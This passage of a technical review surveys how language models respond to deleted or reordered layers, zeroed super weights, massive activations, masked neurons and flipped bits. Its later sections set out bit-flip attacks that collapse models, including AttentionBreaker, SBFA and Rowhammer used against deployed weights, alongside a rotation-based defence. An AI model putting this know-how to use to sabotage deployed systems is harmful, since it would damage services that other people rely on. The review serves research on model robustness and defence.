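| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention focuses on the previous few tokens, and disturbing the first layer is catastrophic |
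| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning and context | This information becomes easier to read, but predictions barely improve |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidates for the next token | More neurons raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | More neurons lower the probability of particular tokens |

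To see how predictions develop, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, a method called the logit lens. They also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, which fits the idea that late layers sharpen predictions.

"Ensembling" could also explain why the middle layers are robust. If many parts of the model contribute to the same prediction, losing one of them rarely changes it. Another possible reason is the correction between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found, though they did not see it in GPT-2 or Phi.

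The deletion results support only a division into early, middle and late layers. The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the other measurements. Lad and colleagues say stages can overlap within a single layer. In the version presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they still call the stages a hypothesis and rename the last one "residual calibration".

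### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare layers to painters who each add a few strokes to a canvas and pass it on. They disturbed a block of middle layers in Llama-2-7B without retraining the model, and gradually widened the block. Their main score is the median over several benchmarks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and the undisturbed model scores 1.

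Skipping the middle layers did more harm than running them in reverse order, which did more harm than running them in random order. The layers therefore still contribute something useful when their inputs come from the wrong place in the stack. Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the centre layer did the most harm by far and soon reduced the score to chance. Repeating one layer pushed the residual stream out of its usual range, so running the wrong layer can do more harm than running none.

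Sun and colleagues also gave all the layers in a block the same input and averaged their outputs. This did less harm than skipping them but more than reversing them. For M layers with input x, the average is

x + (c₁ + … + c_M)/M,

so each layer contributes only 1/M of its addition. With ten layers, 90% of each addition is lost. Feeding the averaged result back through the block three times improved the score, and the best number of repeats was roughly proportional to M. We would expect this if the repeats mainly make up for the shrinkage.

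Running layers in parallel hurt maths performance most. In one problem about the cost of clothes, the disturbed model set up the right calculations but wrote that 3 × 16.50 is 50.50 and 3 × 42 is 142. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### How the task changes the verdict

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested the base version of each model and three versions further trained in different ways. Removing one of the most critical layers reduced accuracy on maths problems by 60% to 80%. These were layer 23 in Qwen and mainly layers 15 and 18 in Llama, and further training did not change which layers were critical.

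On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that factual recall has no critical layers. That conclusion can't hold for the earliest layers, because removing layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama left the models unable to write coherent text. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently but got the maths wrong.

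The comparison doesn't separate the effect of maths from the effect of answer length. A maths solution takes many steps, and one mistake can make it wrong, while a factual answer may take only a few words. Nepal and colleagues also found that the way tokens group together changed most around the critical layers, but they used only one long prompt per task and call this analysis exploratory.

The scoring method can change the result even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers mattered. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle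 and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

Song and colleagues attribute these drops to lost reasoning and coherence, but some may have a simpler cause. If a model ranks the right option highest but writes it in an unexpected format or fails to stop, the first method can mark it right and the second can mark it wrong.

They also conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but their results vary between models. On GSM8K, the school maths problems, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B could lower the score by more than 50 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was most sensitive to deletions in its early and middle layers, which roughly agrees with Nepal and colleagues' results for the same model. When Llama had to look up a value by its key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, while deleting any later layer had almost no effect.

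Falcon-H1, which combines attention with a recurrent state, shows a similar dependence on the task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports tests that switched off either attention or the recurrent components in a third of the model's layers. Switching off the recurrent components in the early third cut MMLU accuracy from 57% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while switching them off in the late third left it at 54%. Switching off attention in the middle third cut GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero.

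### Tolerance, then a cliff

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the block that changed the direction of the stream least, using the angular distance

d = arccos(s)/π,

where s is the cosine similarity between the last token's stream before and after the block. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a distance of 0.10. After removing the block with the smallest distance, they "healed" the model with a short round of fine-tuning on general web text.

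Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and originally answered about 69% of the MMLU questions correctly. Its accuracy stayed almost flat until 40% to 50% of the layers were deleted, then dropped sharply to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. After 20 deletions, accuracy was still close to its original level, whereas a steady decline over 40 deletions, about 1.1 points per layer, would have reduced it to 47%. Model B showed the same pattern in the earlier example of two damage curves. The drop came when about 35% of layers had been deleted in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

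Without healing, the loss on ordinary text rose fairly sharply to the level of random guessing at about the point where accuracy dropped. After healing, the loss rose slowly and linearly, with no jump at that point. Past that point, a healed model can therefore still predict text reasonably well even though it can no longer answer the questions. Gromov and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that most tokens in ordinary text don't require the knowledge that MMLU tests, so losing that knowledge barely changes the average loss.

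The sharp drop in accuracy may occur partly because layers can compensate for one another. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports Llama3-8B's accuracy on difficult science questions with layers deleted from the middle of the model.

| Layers deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 82.8% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 18 | 81.7% |
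| 19 | 82.7% |
| 16 and 17 | 63.5% |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0% |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7% |

Deleting layer 18 or layer 19 alone left the model answering about 82% or 83% of the questions correctly, but deleting both reduced this to 66%. A researcher who tested only single deletions would have classed each layer as dispensable. The paper's explanation is that a clear preference for the right answer emerges abruptly around layer 18, and that deleting the layers just before this point prevents that preference from forming.

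The damage depends on which layers are removed as well as how many. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, removing layers from the end of the stack raised perplexity to 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in Qwen. Removing randomly chosen layers from Mistral gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three selections.

This may help explain why Sun and colleagues describe a gradual decline when they skipped layers of Llama-2-7B. They always removed a block centred on the middle of the stack, while Gromov and colleagues searched for the block that changed the stream least. Sun and colleagues also combined several benchmarks, which can smooth out sudden drops that happen at different points. Retraining didn't always help them either. Fine-tuning on science questions improved the model when they skipped fewer than 30% of its layers, but made it worse when they skipped more.

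### Damage to long reasoning

A model can keep most of its next-token predictions and still go wrong in a long answer. Suppose a deletion changes 5% of the top predictions, the smallest share in Lad and colleagues' range. If the changes were independent, the chance of no change would be 49% over 14 tokens and 0.6% over 100. Most changes may be harmless, such as a different choice of synonym, but a wrong digit in a calculation carries over into every later step.

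*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) provides direct evidence of such damage. It studies test-time scaling, the accuracy a model gains by spending more computation on a problem, for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Removing even a few layers could eliminate this gain while scores on knowledge tests remained stable. The pruned models got stuck in loops, explored fewer different solutions and checked their own work less. A small amount of fine-tuning repaired little of the damage.

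Accuracy on easy problems can understate the damage to a model. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), which deals with pruning more generally, reports that a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K but 14 points on AIME, a much harder maths competition. Even on GSM8K, the pruned model used twice as many tokens for its reasoning, 799 instead of 386.

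Long answers alone don't seem to cause the failure. When Gromov and colleagues had the pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of deletions. On GSM8K, accuracy declined as soon as they removed any layers. The MMLU result is weaker evidence because the full model scored only about 43% with this method, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

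Other studies disagree about which abilities fail first. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaMA-7B kept relatively strong reasoning scores at 50% pruning, while question answering declined faster. Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers label their tests. Gromov and colleagues classify HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, as a reasoning test, and found that any pruning lowered the score. Song and colleagues classify it as a test of commonsense knowledge and found that deleting a single middle or late layer made almost no difference.

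## Collapse caused by a single weight, channel or few neurons

Setting just one of Mistral 7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero makes the model fail, even though it can lose about a third of its layers, with a little retraining afterward, before its MMLU scores collapse. Results like this are the strongest evidence that language models are not robust in general.

### From one weight to failed output

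Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed a single weight in Llama-7B, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They call this weight a super weight. As a control, they kept it and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight, and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

Llama-7B's super weight is in the feed-forward step of layer 2 (counting from 0). It is part of the down projection, the matrix that returns the expanded vector to its normal length. Each weight in this matrix connects one neuron to one entry of the output, and the super weight connects neuron 7,003 to entry 3,968.

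In the intact model, this neuron takes an unusually large value, which the super weight multiplies. To use invented numbers, if the neuron has a value of 200 while the others are around 1, and the super weight is 2 while the others are around 0.02, the product is 400. The other 11,007 products that feed the same entry have mixed signs and typically add up to only about 2, so this one product determines the result. The skip connections then carry this huge entry, the super activation, through all later layers. Its size and position are the same for every prompt. Its net effect on the final prediction is to keep the probability of very common tokens down.

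When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the super activation shrank by 75%. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0%. The damaged model seems to favour tokens that are frequent in any text.

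The super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues restored it but left the weight at zero, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 35% to 50%, compared with 70% for the intact model. This recovers a little over 40% of the loss. The true figure may be lower, because on two of the tests the restored model's reported scores equal the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the model recovered about 31% of the loss. The rest of the damage may come from other tokens, because the super weight feeds the same entry in every token's vector.

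Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. They write that these weights always lie in an early layer, but they list one of OLMo-7B's four in layer 24 of 32.

### Why a model depends on a constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described these huge values before Yu and colleagues traced them to single weights. They count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of some 40,000 activations at a middle layer qualified. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations were at entries 1415 and 2533 in the vectors of the first token and the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for this model feeds entry 2533 in the layer where the massive activations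 first appear. The two teams used different methods, so this agreement makes both results more credible.

Setting the four activations to zero drove perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their average over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The model therefore needs a large constant, not the small differences in these values between texts. The dominant channel of LLaDA-8B, which Conzelmann and colleagues also set to zero, may play a similar role.

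Normalisation helps to explain why a constant matters. Suppose one entry of a token's vector is 2,000 and the other 4,095 are 0.2. The root mean square is about 31, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.006. Without the large entry, the root mean square is 0.2 and the ordinary entries become 1, more than 150 times as large. Later layers then receive a vector quite unlike the usual one for this token.

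Sun and colleagues found that, once massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. These tokens get slightly positive attention scores, and many other scores are negative. For example, if the first token scores 1 and 99 others score −6, softmax gives the first token 92% of the attention. If its score also drops to −6, it gets 1%, and the head mixes in information from the other tokens instead.

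Sun and colleagues trained models with extra keys and values built in as constants for attention, and these models did not develop massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a different attempt to make massive activations unnecessary, by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. These models still developed the massive activation, inside that channel. The two results are compatible if models need a constant for attention, because the protected channel may not have supplied one.

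*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations raised perplexity sharply in some models but hardly at all in others, such as Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

### A replication with two conflicting measures

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). The table shows the results for the five models in which they zeroed published super weights. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions, mostly with four options.

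| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose enormously in all five models, but OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly. The accuracy test picks whichever of the given options has the lowest perplexity, as in one of Song and colleagues' scoring methods. If damage raises the right answer's perplexity from 10 to 40,000 and the best wrong answer's from 20 to 50,000, the test still marks the model as correct.

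This explains how accuracy can stay above chance, but not why it did so only in OLMo-7B. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that larger models have more spare capacity, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large, and both fell to chance. A simpler possibility is that the test zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights instead in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were larger than those in OLMo-1B, but a weight's contribution is its size times the value of its neuron. A weight of 1.2 contributes only 0.012 if the neuron's value is 0.01, while a weight of 0.8 contributes 400 if the value is 500.

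Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage does not occur in all language models. Their test can't establish this, because they didn't use Yu and colleagues' method to search the five models for super weights. That method is to run one prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages tested, so one prompt is probably enough.

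Moderate changes to many important weights can also ruin a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the weights they had classed as super weights and kept everything else fixed, both OLMo models' accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%. The trained weights changed by 8% on average. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 61% to 64%, although the researchers ran this control only once.

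### Masking a few neurons

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core*, studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that describe images and that each contain a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons by importance and set them to zero, one after another in LLaVA-1.5 and in steps of 100 in InstructBLIP.

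They counted a model as collapsed when the latest step raised perplexity at least tenfold and the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image, was 22 or lower. The intact models scored about 30.

| Where the researchers masked | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded vector | 5 neurons | 1,200 to 10,600 neurons |
| Output of the down projection | 4 entries | 1,000 to 14,400 entries |

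In LLaVA, masking the same few neurons was enough to cause collapse on pictures of all ten kinds of object, and perplexity rose more than a thousandfold. InstructBLIP's threshold depended on the object. Its perplexity rose 31- to 152-fold when the researchers masked the expanded vector, and usually more than a thousandfold when they masked the output. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect in both models.

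Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked the two models' neurons differently. They used only the size of each activation for LLaVA, but multiplied it by the gradient for InstructBLIP. The gradient measures how much a tiny change would affect the loss. A massive activation can have a very small gradient, because normalisation makes a change from 2,000 to 2,001 almost irrelevant, even though a change to zero is disastrous. InstructBLIP's most critical neurons may therefore have ranked low. Its language model descends from Llama-7B, where removing one weight is enough to cause collapse, so a much smaller critical set may exist. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest set.

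The four critical entries in LLaVA lie in layers 1 and 30, two in each. LLaVA's language model descends from Llama-2-7B, which has massive activations in two entries. With layers numbered the same way, these activations appear in layer 1 and begin to fade at about layer 30. The model may create and later remove them through the four masked entries, but this is only a guess, because Lu and colleagues don't give the exact positions of those entries.

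LLaVA and InstructBLIP both failed in two stages, with their descriptions getting worse before perplexity jumped. On pictures of cars, masking the first four neurons in LLaVA lowered the CLIP score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Masking a fifth raised perplexity to about 8,600. InstructBLIP's descriptions got worse over the first 1,100 masked neurons and began to include stray tokens such as "archivi". Its perplexity jumped at 1,200 neurons.

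Lu and colleagues think that errors build up until the model can no longer correct them. In LLaVA, the fifth neuron to be masked might instead cause most of the damage by itself. Masking that neuron first would show which explanation is right.

### Critical weights scattered through the model

A search that combines a weight's size with its gradient can find many weights that are critical as a group. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight θ by

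WAG = −θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ,

where ℓ is the loss. For small changes, this predicts the effect of shrinking the weight. If θ is 2 and the gradient is −3, the score is 6, and shrinking the weight by 10% should raise the loss by about 0.6.

Masking about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy close to zero on most of four tests of coding, maths and common sense. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did much less damage. Masking 8,000 weights made Qwen3-4B answer a maths problem by repeating the name "Greg".

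Most of these weights lie in the last layers, unlike the super weights. Datta and colleagues didn't look for the smallest set that causes collapse, so fewer than 1,500 might be enough.

The formula doesn't fully explain the damage. It predicts that removing weights with strongly negative scores will lower the loss, but the models also collapsed when Datta and colleagues removed those weights. A prediction for small changes can fail when the change is as large as setting a weight to zero.

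Some models have larger critical parts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are critical.

### Flipped bits

Computers store weights as bits, and a memory fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a scale factor. If the number is 5 and the scale is 0.01, the weight is 0.05. Flipping the highest bit turns 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23.

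*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) reported that flipping three bits in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B reduced its MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 0%. *SBFA* (2025) reported that flipping one bit reduced accuracy to near zero in several models.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested this more systematically. They used several search methods, including AttentionBreaker, to pick 64 bits per method in each of three models, then flipped the bits one at a time. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips raised perplexity above 1,000, but 63 of the 64 reduced MMLU accuracy by only 10% to 50% of its original 47.1%.

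The scoring method may again explain the difference. For 60 of these bits, the damaged model's top choice was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions. Wang and colleagues probably compared only the four letters, because accuracy could not have stayed so high if they had counted all of those answers as wrong. The 0% score in the 2024 test is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that this test did count invalid answers as wrong.

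The models differed greatly. In Mistral 7B, 62 of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker selected each cut accuracy by at least half when flipped. In Gemma-2-2B, none of its bits had a serious effect, although an older search method found three that cut accuracy by at least half. Gemma is therefore less vulnerable to the searches tested so far, but not immune.

Random bit flips rarely hit a critical weight. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of the main weight matrices in OPT-125M, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen examined some of these failures and found single flips that could reproduce the collapse. The affected weights all multiplied the same outlier channel, whose value was about 6, while neighbouring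 channels stayed within about ±0.2. Multiplying by 6 turns a weight error of 1.28 into an error of 7.7, compared with 0.26 when multiplying by 0.2.

Their defence spreads the outlier over many channels. It multiplies the activations X by a rotation Q and the weights W by its reverse, which leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

Rotation can defend against bit flips by spreading a large value across many channels. In two dimensions, it can turn (6, 0) into (4.2, 4.2). Spread evenly over OPT-125M's 768 channels, a value of 6 becomes about 0.2 in each. With this defence, Liu and Chen saw no failures in 1,000 trials of random flips, and reproducing a particular one-bit failure required changing thousands of bits. Processing a prompt took 5% to 14% longer. An attacker could still target the embedding table, the normalisation weights or the scale factors, which the defence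 doesn't protect.

### Why one number can matter more than a layer

The number of altered values is a poor guide to the size of the disturbance. Losing a layer of Llama-2-7B, which contains about 200 million weights, is not necessarily worse than losing four activations. When a researcher deletes a middle layer, the skip connections still carry the massive activations to later layers. Those layers receive vectors of roughly the usual length, attention can still concentrate on its usual tokens, and the remaining layers may offset part of the loss.

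Zeroing the massive activations removes nearly all the length of the first token's vector. Based on Sun and colleagues' figures, it also rotates the vector by more than 75 degrees, well beyond the roughly 40 degrees at which the plateau in GPT-2 ended. Later tokens attend to the altered vector in layer after layer, so the damage spreads through the text.

Collapse also requires a large change in the value. On ordinary text, the largest massive activation in Llama-2-7B varies by about 5% around its average without causing problems. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy.

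Deleting the layer that contains a super weight also removes the weight, which may be one reason why deleting a model's earliest layers does so much damage.

All these experiments require direct access to weights or activations. Someone attacking a deployed model would therefore have to alter its memory, for example with Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory repeatedly until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Wang and colleagues only simulated the bit flips in software. They assume that an attacker finds critical bits in a public model and then flips the same bits in a deployed one.
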